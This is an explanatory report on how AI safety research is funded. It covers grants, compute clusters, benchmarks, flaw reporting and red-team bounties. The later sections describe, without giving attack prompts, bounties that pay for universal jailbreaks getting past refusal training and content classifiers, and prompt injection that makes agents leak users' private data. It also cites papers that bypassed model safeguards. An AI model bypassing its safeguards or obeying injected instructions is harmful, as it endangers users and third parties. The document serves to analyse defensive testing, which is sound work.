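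A small part of the base is set aside for Resolution to give away, partly to outside alignment research and partly to shared infrastructure that Resolution depends on. These grants could work better than their size suggests, because researchers who use a tool every day, unlike the companies that overlooked OpenSSL, are well placed to notice that a single exhausted volunteer maintains it.

### A foundation tied to a developer

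The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger donor than any of these. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion in grants over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It had earlier pledged $25 billion without giving a timeline.

Only part of the $1 billion concerns AI safety. On 1 June the foundation announced more than $130 million in first grants for AI resilience, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026). OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides the programme into four areas: engineered pandemic prevention, critical computer system protection, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people. Only some of the $130 million therefore goes to model safety, though the work on pandemics and computer security also addresses ways people might misuse AI.

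Other purposes have together received more. The foundation had already announced $100 million for using AI against Alzheimer's disease and $250 million for research on "economic futures", according to an interview with the head of its resilience programme, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. In October the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 community organisations, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). With the AI resilience money, these sums come to about $530 million, of which AI resilience accounts for roughly a quarter.

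By early December 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Its giving has grown quickly from $7.6 million in 2024. It gave about $41 million in 2025, but almost none of that was for AI safety, because $40.5 million went to a fund for community organisations, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

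A billion dollars is only 0.6% of the foundation's stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which here would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation does not count as a private foundation. It also cannot spend its shares until it sells them or borrows against them, which partly justifies a slower start.

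The OpenAI Foundation's board and programme heads decide where its money goes. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined the board in September, according to the foundation. He can bring expert judgement to the safety grants, but applicants are still seeking money from a donor whose assets are nearly all shares in one AI company.

### Credits instead of cash

AI companies also give researchers credits that cover a set amount of use of their models or computers. Thinking Machines, which sells a model-training service, offers research grants of up to $50,000 in credits. In August 2026 OpenAI gave 14 projects a total of $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits. More than 400 people and organisations had applied, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). The projects mostly study economic opportunity and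 how societies can adapt to AI, with AI safety as one topic among several. Each project runs for six months and receives, on average, about $71,000 in cash and up to the same amount in credits.

Computing credits cost a company less than their face value. A company that gives a researcher $50,000 in credits may spend only $20,000 to provide the computing, or even less if the machines would otherwise have stood idle. The researcher gains the full $50,000 only if she would have bought that much computing anyway. A team that needs to hire an engineer gains little, since it cannot pay a salary in credits.

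Usage credits from AI developers can be the right gift for someone who tests models. Running a long benchmark on a commercial model is expensive, and its developer can cover that cost for less than any charity can. But a benchmark that compares five developers' models needs credits from all five, and a researcher who relies on credits has to ask each company for help in measuring its faults. A cash grant for research expenses, as in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, avoids this because the researcher can choose which models to buy time on.

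### What suits maintenance and what suits new projects

| Instrument | Who decides | Typical size | Main conditions | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call (Open Philanthropy's technical call, 2025) | Funder's staff | $50,000 to $5 million | Preference for listed topics; overhead of at most 10% | About two months after a full proposal |
| Pooled fund (Alignment Project, 2025–26) | UK AI Security Institute | £50,000 to £1 million | Alignment research | Nearly seven months from launch to first awards |
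| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders' scores, then donors | Tens of thousands to a few million dollars | At least one strong supporter, in practice | Several months per round |
| Large single grant (Resolution, 2026) | Coefficient Giving's staff | $160 million | $52 million tied to hiring and computing needs | Six weeks |
| Foundation tied to a developer (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) | Board and programme heads | More than $130 million across the first AI resilience grants | Fit with the foundation's programmes | Ten weeks from pledge to first resilience grants |
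| Credits (OpenAI, 2026) | The company | Up to about $71,000 per project, plus cash | Usable only on the company's services | Six-month projects |

Existing channels serve new projects fairly well. Open calls and pooled funds reach people no grantmaker has met, and they suit work with a clear beginning and end, such as building a benchmark. Credits can pay for a first experiment. A large conditional grant suits a new organisation with a known leader, because the funder can commit enough money for serious hiring without releasing it all at once.

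Maintenance needs money that continues after a project is no longer new. Of these, a long renewal like Epoch's fits best because it lets an organisation employ people to keep data and benchmarks current. To get one, an organisation usually has to be large enough for the funder to know it. For smaller tools, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method lets one informed recommender secure funding for a project that others overlook, although the maintainers may have to apply again the next time they need money.

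An open call can pay for upkeep if the funder invites such work, as Open Philanthropy did when it invited people to move existing tests onto Inspect. But a typical project grant under its technical call lasted six months to two years, and the software still needs updates after that. Large users such as Resolution might fill some of this gap by regranting, at little administrative cost. So far this regranting is a small budget inside one grant, and maintainers could rely on it only if it became a common condition of large grants.

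## What shared infrastructure has the money built, and who uses it?

Charities have paid for computing time, benchmarks and test tasks that researchers outside the AI companies use. Governments have paid for similar things, sometimes for the same researchers, so readers can compare what each bought.

### Computing power

In February 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, opened a free computing cluster for AI safety researchers. According to the center's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*, the cluster has 256 A100 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, with eight in each of 32 machines in Oracle's cloud.

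Researchers who want to use the cluster must propose a project and get approval from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS's *New Project Approval Form* allows the project's leader to start with up to four collaborators and sets no cap on their total computing time. But every job joins a queue, where it moves up faster if it needs few GPUs, has waited a long time or comes from a group that has used the cluster little so far. Jobs need permission to run for more than 48 hours. In the weeks before major conference deadlines, demand is so high that it may be impossible to reserve any machines. Leaders must also report their progress at reviews three times a year.

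CAIS excludes work that improves AI's general capabilities, even if the improvement would also make a model safer. Without this rule, a safety charity could subsidise ordinary AI progress. The rule is hard to apply, though, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either safety or capabilities work.

The Center for AI Safety (2023) counted about 200 users, 63 projects and 32 papers by November 2023. A year later, the Center for AI Safety (2024) reported totals of about 350 researchers and 109 papers, with over 4,000 citations. Some of the papers are about breaking safeguards. One team automatically bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models, and another spent a few hundred dollars to make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

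Some of these papers would have existed without the cluster. When CAIS surveyed its users in 2023, 70% of the laboratories that replied said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster, and the rest said it had sped them up significantly. Laboratories that get free GPUs have a reason to overstate how much the cluster helped, so 70% is probably too high.

Open Philanthropy gave CAIS about $11 million in three general grants, which also had to cover CAIS's research and advocacy. The first was $5.16 million in November 2022, according to *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (Open Philanthropy, 2022). The second was about $4 million in April 2023. The third was an "exit grant" of $1.87 million in October 2023, which Open Philanthropy (2023) expected to support CAIS for about a year.

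By September 2025, the Center for AI Safety was accepting new outside applicants for computing time only if they already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

Funders can also buy computing for a single laboratory. Open Philanthropy gave $1.44 million over three years for a computing cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. A neighbouring research centre also used the cluster. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records a further $2.59 million over three years for the laboratory's computing. Steinhardt's students don't have to compete with hundreds of other users before a deadline, but the computing may sit idle when they don't need it.

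In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), according to Northeastern Global News (2024). NDIF lets researchers examine and change what happens inside large models whose weights anyone can download. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a paper by its developers, explains why this was needed. Large models need more hardware and engineering than most academic groups have. Among the papers surveyed on the inner workings of models, about 61% of those since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a widely used knowledge test, long after much better ones were available.

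NDIF keeps one copy of a model loaded for researchers to share, whereas on an ordinary cluster each researcher loads her own. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least eleven of CAIS's 80-gigabyte GPUs. Ten researchers with separate copies would need at least 110.

To use NDIF, a researcher writes an experiment on her own computer with NNsight, a free software library. She might switch on three of the model's neurons and see whether it completes "The truth is the" with "lie". NNsight sends her instructions to NDIF, which runs them on the loaded model and returns only the results she asked to save. A short experiment may take a fraction of a second.

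| | CAIS cluster | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | General grants to CAIS | $9 million from the NSF |
| Hardware | 256 A100 GPUs | Eight H200 and 24 A40 GPUs |
| New outside users | Schmidt Sciences grantees (September 2025) | Researchers and students with an American affiliation or collaborator |
| What a user gets | GPUs for up to 48 hours per job | Shared use of a loaded model |
| Reported papers | 109 by the end of 2024 | More than 110, including papers that used only NNsight |

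The figures for NDIF's hardware and papers come from NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, and its access rules come from NDIF's *The Fabric*. The paper counts are a poor guide to which facility was better value, because researchers can also run NNsight on their own machines. NDIF seems the better choice for studying the inside of an existing open model, but a group that wants to train its own model still needs something like the cluster.

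The philanthropic cluster may also have contributed to the public facility, NDIF. CAIS's list of papers includes several by David Bau, who now directs NDIF, and by colleagues who helped build it.

### Benchmarks

Schmidt Sciences also paid for SafeBench, a Center for AI Safety competition for new safety benchmarks. *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the center's newsletter issue that announced the winners, reports that the competition received nearly one hundred entries and awarded $250,000 to eight of them, in three first prizes of $50,000 and five second prizes of $20,000. The judges considered how clearly an entry measured safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to score.

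The donor spent about $2,500 in prize money per entry, far less than a benchmark costs to build, but about ninety teams won nothing for their work. Many of these teams would probably have built their benchmarks anyway, because academics can publish papers about them.

Cybench, one of the three top winners, contains forty tasks from professional cybersecurity contests in which competitors break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. Before it won the $50,000 prize, Open Philanthropy had already funded it through a 2023 call, and Anthropic and the British and American AI institutes had used it.

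Cybench reported in August 2024 that the best model tested solved 17.5% of its tasks without hints. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of the tasks it was given, with thirty attempts at each. The extra attempts make the rise look steeper than it was, but after about eighteen months Anthropic could no longer learn much from Cybench about how good its best model was.

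A second top winner, AgentDojo, measures how well AI agents resist prompt injection. It has 97 realistic tasks and more than 600 security tests. Other researchers can add new attacks and defences, which should keep it useful for longer than a fixed list of questions if people continue to add them.

### Test tasks and the software that runs them

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do by themselves, has paid outsiders for individual test tasks. In December 2023 it offered bounties for tasks that would take a skilled person at least two hours, and it accepted ideas, detailed specifications and finished tasks. Unlike red-team bounties, which reward people for finding failures, these bounties pay for the tests themselves. A charity can use them to get tasks from a biologist or a network engineer it could not afford to employ full-time.

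A finished task needs clear instructions, a working computer environment and a reliable way to score the result. If the scoring has a mistake, a capable model may fail or a weak one may pass, so METR has to check the tasks it buys.

Once a task exists, a tester needs software to run it. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released for free in May 2024, does this for models from many companies. The tester supplies the tasks, chooses how the model will attempt them (for example, with or without access to a command line) and picks a scoring method. Inspect then runs the model and records everything it does. A team can write a test once and use it on each new model.

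British taxpayers pay for Inspect, but a companion collection of ready-made tests also has other support. The institute created the collection with Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Outside contributors write many of the tests. The collection includes Cybench and AgentDojo, so a researcher can run either without rebuilding its environment.

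METR used to maintain its own evaluation software, Vivaria, but has since moved its main measurements to Inspect, a public tool funded by the British government. This is roughly how shared infrastructure should work, because METR's donors no longer have to pay for a duplicate tool. But METR, like everyone else who uses Inspect, now depends on that government's budget.

### Reporting channels

FLARE-AI is a free, open-source form for reporting flaws in AI systems. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. At present, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on chatbots from three companies has to find and complete three different forms, and many AI researchers do not know that OpenAI and Anthropic have them. With FLARE-AI, she would complete a single form with eight steps.

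1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs her to the proper authorities and goes no further, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
2. She describes the flaw and the systems it affects. The form uses her earlier answers to leave out irrelevant questions. Only six fields are compulsory, but she can fill in up to thirty.
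3. The form links to company policies that the behaviour may violate and suggests where to send the report.
4. She gets a report in a standard format that both people and software can read. She can download it and stop there, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy.
5. If she wants to send it, she chooses from dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases, and FLARE-AI delivers it to all of them.

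The details in the second stage matter because developers offer one model in many versions and through many products. A flaw in Claude may appear on Anthropic's website but not in another company's coding tool, and most existing forms identify the system only by the model's name.

Security researchers tested early versions of the FLARE-AI form on flaws they had found, and their complaints led to clearer wording and "unknown" options. There is no evidence yet that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sending an unrepaired jailbreak to a dozen inboxes also makes it more likely to leak. The form cannot protect researchers from lawsuits, because that protection depends on each company's safe harbour.

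The AI Incident Database, one of the twelve systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, is a public archive where a journalist or regulator can look up past AI failures. Its form has nineteen fields, seven of them required, and it is one of only three of the twelve systems that accept anonymous reports. It does not pass reports on to the companies that could fix the problem.

The database suits someone whom a hiring tool has already treated unfairly, since the harm has happened and the public has reason to know. It is a poor first place to report a working jailbreak, because publication would help attackers before the developers could respond. FLARE-AI can send reports to both developers and public databases.

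### Testing closed models in secret

Outsiders who test a closed model usually send their questions through the developer's service. The developer can then see the questions and could train its next model on them. Developers could prevent this by giving testers the model's weights, but they almost never do. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, has been trying to build a way for testers to keep their questions private while developers keep their weights private.

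Its first pilot, in 2024, involved Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of a confidential test. The secure computation took just over a minute. The pilot showed that the software worked, but neither side was using it to protect real secrets.

The second pilot was much more realistic. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how, in the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from AILuminate, a benchmark run by MLCommons. Both sides put their encrypted material into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its operator should not be able to read. Both sides had to approve all the code before it could run, and the hardware then proved that the enclave was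 running that code. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

Google's code for running the model was a trade secret, so AVERI could not read all of it before approving it. OpenMined let Google hide parts of the code, as long as the hidden parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data over the network. AVERI could then be confident that the hidden code would not leak its questions.

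In practice the guarantee was weaker. Adapting all of Google's code would have taken too much engineering, so some of it was neither inspected nor on the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's services also signed the proof of what the enclave was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and nobody published a score, so the public did not learn from the pilot whether Gemini is safe. The pilot also did not show that the method would work for the most capable models. Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family and fitted on a single GPU, whereas a large model needs many. OpenMined's next goal is to link several encrypted machines.

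The chipmaker Nvidia estimated the extra computing cost at under 5%. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, so a charity that wants more tests of this kind might do better to fund standard contracts and reusable, pre-approved code than hardware.

### Upkeep

All of this infrastructure still costs money after the first grant runs out. At an illustrative price of $1 per GPU per hour, running CAIS's 256 GPUs for a year would cost about $2.2 million, more than Open Philanthropy's entire exit grant. The GPUs are also ageing, and each new generation of open models makes them less adequate.

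Public money can last longer, though it is not automatically secure. The NSF's National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which also supplies computing to NDIF, began as a pilot that was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), before the NSF moved to make it permanent. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it, Bruch (2026) reports, which is $7 million a year for coordination, training and support. NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. The NSF's examples of their work include identifying crop pests and planning cancer treatment, and few concern safety.

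Benchmarks lose value even if somebody keeps paying for the computers. If test questions get into a model's training data, a high score may reflect only memorized answers. Secret testing reduces this risk, and so does METR's practice of keeping most of its tasks private. MLCommons keeps reserve questions for AILuminate to replace those in use, so AVERI had unused ones for its test.

Reserve questions do not help with saturation, because a model that can solve forty published tasks can probably solve forty hidden ones of the same difficulty. A benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models long before they solve every task. If every leading model solves the same 36 of the forty, only the other four can separate them, and a lucky success on one of those makes a model look much better than its rivals.

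The remedy is to write harder tasks, which cost more because experts need longer to write and check them. A prize such as SafeBench's does not pay for this work, since winners can spend the money as they like and gain more professionally from publishing a new benchmark than from extending an old one. METR's task payments suit it better, because a funder can repeat them whenever models catch up. A funder could also pay half of a benchmark grant for the first set of tasks and hold the rest until models solve, say, three-quarters of them.

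## How does a red-team bounty for an AI model work?

A red-team bounty pays people for finding failures in an AI model, unlike METR's payments, which are for test tasks. The developer's rules determine which failures qualify, who may look for them, and whether anyone else learns of them. OpenAI's bounty on biological risks is a useful example because the company has run it on four models or products since July 2025 and changed the rules along the way.

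### One programme from start to finish

OpenAI begins a red-team bounty with a public call that names the model, the challenge and the reward. The first call, *Agent bio bug bounty* (OpenAI, 2025), covered ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (OpenAI, 2025) followed within weeks, and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) the next spring. In July 2026, OpenAI turned these rounds into a standing private programme and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

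| Applications open | Model or product | Challenge | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | Five questions on biology | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| July 2026 onwards | GPT-5.6 | A predefined biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

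The 2025 rounds also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several jailbreaks. OpenAI dropped this second prize in 2026, though it may still pay smaller amounts for partial success.

Anyone can apply, but OpenAI chooses who takes part. For the GPT-5 round, applicants had three weeks to send their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI wanted people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical or biological risk, and it also invited red-teamers it already trusted. It has good reason to be selective, since a tester who succeeds ends up with dangerous answers and a way to get more. Selecting testers also keeps the number of reports manageable, which the volunteers at curl could not do. However, it may exclude skilled people who have no track record.

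Successful applicants, who must already have ChatGPT accounts, sign a confidentiality agreement and get access to the bounty platform. They then attack the product named in the call. For GPT-5.5, this was only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, so a jailbreak that worked on the same model in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation would have been out of scope. Developers put different safeguards around a model in different products, so a result from one may not hold in another.

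The GPT-5.5 challenge was to find one prompt that gets answers to all five questions "from a clean chat without prompting moderation". Because the same prompt has to work for every question, the tester can't tailor an attack to each. Starting from a clean chat, she also can't weaken the model's refusals over a long conversation first. And she must not set off moderation, the separate checks on what users ask and what the model writes. OpenAI therefore pays for an attack that gets past both the model's training to refuse and these checks. The first call, in July 2025, had no explicit condition about moderation; OpenAI added it for GPT-5.

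Because the questions are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the cut from ten questions to five made the bounty easier. If a prompt had an independent 80% chance of getting a usable answer to each question, it would clear five questions in a single run about 33% of the time and ten about 11% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a prompt that defeats a safeguard on one question will often defeat it on the next. Five hard questions may also be tougher than ten mixed ones.

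Someone then has to judge the answers. A model that stops refusing may still give a vague or wrong reply, and it takes a biologist to tell such a reply from real help. OpenAI has not published a marking scale for its bounty. The fixed questions make judging easier because the company can work out in advance what a dangerous answer to each would contain. They also make triage simpler than in an open programme, where each report may describe a different kind of fault in a different product.

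In its calls for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first person who cleared every question. The researcher in the earlier example, who spends $10,000 worth of her time on a search, would need a 40% chance of winning to break even at $25,000, and a 20% chance at $50,000. A 40% chance of coming first is hard to achieve against other vetted specialists, so the higher reward probably matters to anyone who treats this as paid work. In its July announcement, OpenAI no longer limits the reward to the first universal jailbreak, but it doesn't promise to pay a second finder.

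OpenAI's published rules, unlike the Internet Bug Bounty's, don't require a fix before a tester is paid. OpenAI cites "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" as part of its evidence that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement, if any, came from the bounty.

An ordinary bug bounty ends with publication, but the findings of a red-team bounty for an AI model may never be published. The confidentiality agreement in the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but because the agreement covers all findings, the public depends on OpenAI for any account of what testers found. The scope is also becoming harder to follow. At the end of October 2026, the public notice from OpenAI (2026) still named GPT-5.6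 and not GPT-6 Astra, but the company has promised to tell its researchers, not the public, about later changes.

### How Anthropic's bounty differs

Anthropic runs a similar private programme through HackerOne, which also ran the Internet Bug Bounty. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, sets a reward of up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that gets past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check users' messages and the model's replies. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biological questions and try to get detailed answers to them.

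Anthropic's definition of "universal" seems a little looser than OpenAI's. Anthropic asks for a general technique that works across a wide range of prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round asked for a single prompt that would get every question answered. A method that needs rewording for each question might therefore qualify with Anthropic but not with OpenAI. Anthropic also pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are, which suits jailbreaks because they can partly succeed. A tester whose jailbreak yields four good answers and one poor one can more reliably expect some payment from Anthropic than from OpenAI, although Anthropic keeps the rubric private and decides at its sole discretion.

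Testers get free access to a special copy of the model, with the same filters as the newest public model, so they don't have to pay for thousands of failed attempts. Anthropic also uses those attempts to check whether its monitoring detects them. An attack that gets past the filters is less alarming if the monitoring detects it.

The programme has changed since 2024, when Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered rewards of up to $15,000. That round gave invited testers early access to an unreleased safeguard, and covered chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers and cybersecurity as well as biology. Testing before release is safer because a flaw found then has never been exposed to real attackers. The 2026 programme mainly tests filters already in use, though Anthropic still occasionally runs rounds on filters it hopes to launch.

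Testers may tell people that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need permission to disclose anything else, including a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever testers submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything further. For a researcher who needs publications for her career, these terms make the programme a worse deal than it looks from the reward alone.

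### Public bounties on what agents do

OpenAI launched a very different programme on 25 March 2026. The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) describes as complementing its older bounty for software flaws, is open to the public and leaves out jailbreaks. It covers three kinds of problem:

- harmful behaviour by agents, including prompt injection that makes an agent leak a user's private information
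- leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, such as details of how its models reason
- ways round the company's controls on accounts, such as evading a ban.

Only the first kind is mainly about protecting users or other people. The other two protect OpenAI's secrets and its control over its service, though a ban that people can easily evade also fails to protect other people.

A researcher might discover that text on a web page can make OpenAI's browser agent send a stranger a private document. To report it, she first sets up the test with accounts she owns, including the victim's, because ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* notes that testing must not put anyone's real account at risk. If the agent reaches another company's service through a connector, she must also keep to that company's terms. She then repeats the test, since the hijack has to work at least half the time. (An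 attack that works four times in ten doesn't qualify, however many people it could reach.)

She submits her report to Bugcrowd, which hosts the programme. OpenAI's safety and security teams triage it together and may move it between the two bounties, so she doesn't lose out by picking the wrong one. At launch the top reward was $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a report had to describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and give clear steps for dealing with it.

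That last requirement is the main difference from the bio bounty, where a tester only has to show that the safeguard failed. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements", and anyone who reports a harmful behaviour outside the listed categories also has to identify a discrete remedy.

| Programme, with date of rules | What counts | What it excludes | Who may enter | Top reward | Secrecy |
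|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty (July 2026) | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | Models other than GPT-5.6, since 28 July | Vetted applicants | $50,000 | Confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic model safety bounty (March 2026) | A novel universal jailbreak that yields detailed answers on biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks; ordinary software flaws | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Confidentiality agreement; testers may reveal only that they took part |
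| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Harmful acts by agents; leaks of company secrets; evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks; rule-breaking answers with no real impact | The public | $7,500 | Same basic rules as the security bounty |
| OpenAI security bounty (rules of November 2025, rewards of November 2026) | Ordinary software flaws | What the model says, unless it causes a verifiable security problem | The public | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Silence until OpenAI permits release, with a 90-day target |

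The programmes are either private or public. In a private programme, a developer picks a safeguard that it badly needs to work and pays specialists to attack it using a fixed set of questions. Almost the only findings it accepts are jailbreaks. In a public programme, the developer pays anyone who can show concrete harm of a kind its engineers know how to stop, which mostly excludes jailbreaks.

The rewards for ordinary software flaws are much higher than the $7,500 for safety problems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. The safety figure dates from about seven months before that increase, so the comparison may be slightly unfair. Still, a researcher who can do both kinds of work has a strong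 financial reason to look for software flaws first.

### Why developers refuse to pay for most jailbreaks

When OpenAI launched its first bounty in April 2023 (Fortune, 2023), it argued that model safety issues did not fit well in such a programme because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). It asked people to report them through an unpaid form instead. The quoted sentence was still in the security bounty's rules in November 2025, when OpenAI also listed things it would not reward, such as getting the model to write malicious code or to explain how to do bad things.

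By then the company had already twice offered $25,000 for a jailbreak, which is less inconsistent than it looks. If OpenAI paid $500 for any prompt that made ChatGPT break a content rule, people could submit a thousand rewordings of one trick, and OpenAI would owe $500,000 for a single weakness that it might still be unable to remove. The bio bounty avoids this by paying for one demanding result and capping the cost of each round. Even if there is no direct repair, the company learns that a safeguard it relies on doesn't work.

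The 2023 argument is a good one against an open-ended bounty on jailbreaks, but not against ever paying for them. OpenAI's behavior suggests that it no longer opposes all such payments.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, quote two reasons from Google's rules for not paying for jailbreaks. The first, that full mitigation "may be completely infeasible", is close to OpenAI's reason. The second is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". For example, if a user gets a chatbot to swear, only that user sees it, and he asked for it. But the second reason fails for the most dangerous jailbreaks. If a chatbot helps a user make a pathogen, the people at risk are not in the conversation. This is probably a large part of why biology is the subject on which both OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for jailbreaks.

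OpenAI's current rules reflect the same distinction. The Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. These are easy to find and do little harm, and a public bounty that accepted them would receive many reports of them. But the exclusion also leaves some more harmful jailbreaks without a bounty. A jailbreak that gets useful help with fraud is worse than one that produces rude language, but it doesn't fit a public programme that rules out jailbreaks or a private one about biology.

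### What 264 companies' policies accept

OpenAI and Anthropic are not typical of AI companies. To find out what AI companies in general do with reports of AI faults, Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. The sample ranges from developers of large models to firms that sell AI applications or data science tools. The researchers searched bounty platforms, the web and each company's site for a policy on reporting flaws.

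No reporting channel could be found for 96 companies, or 36%. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% gave little more than an email address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI faults in their policies, though 48% of model developers did.

The researchers then split the AI-related parts of those 48 policies into 422 short passages and labelled each by what it did, such as accepting a type of fault or explaining a refusal. Two of them separately labelled the same random hundred passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One of them labelled the rest. The table gives some of the counts.

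| Type of fault | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The pattern matches OpenAI's two public bounties. Companies readily accept reports of faults that expose data or lead to the loss of their own intellectual property, but are much less willing to accept reports of faults in what the model says. The numbers are small, and eleven mentions of jailbreaking are too few to support a precise rate for the industry. But the order is plausible, because the faults near the top have an identifiable victim and resemble problems security teams already handle.

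Eight policies cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for rejecting these reports, seven said the behaviour was to be expected from such a model, five said it could not be reproduced reliably, and four accepted the risk as low. Only two relied on the argument, which OpenAI had made prominent, that a fault could not be patched. Most companies that reject these reports do so because they don't think the problem is serious enough, so evidence of harm might change their minds, but a better way to repair faults would not.

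Only 33 bounty programs published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for other software flaws. Of the thirteen with separate scales, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No company's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a traditional one.

The researchers classed nine companies as active supporters of AI reports, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and the travel site Skyscanner. Google had a separate programme for abuse of its products. Microsoft published its own severity table for AI faults, with definitions of the attacks it covered, and revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the study. Meta excluded behaviour that testers could not reproduce consistently, and paid less for some flaws, such as those that gave an attacker only limited internal access. Skyscanner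 supplied a sample query to help people test its AI for bias, which most security programmes would not consider a bug.

A company that doesn't mention AI may still act on a report. The researchers put 115 companies in a "silent" group, and one of these, the coding tool Cursor, had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code. The researchers also could not examine private programmes, so they placed OpenAI among eight companies that took AI reports only through an unpaid side channel. But OpenAI's first bio bounty had opened in July 2025, before they finished collecting policies that August. Since the Safety Bug Bounty opened, the label has been wrong for public reports too.

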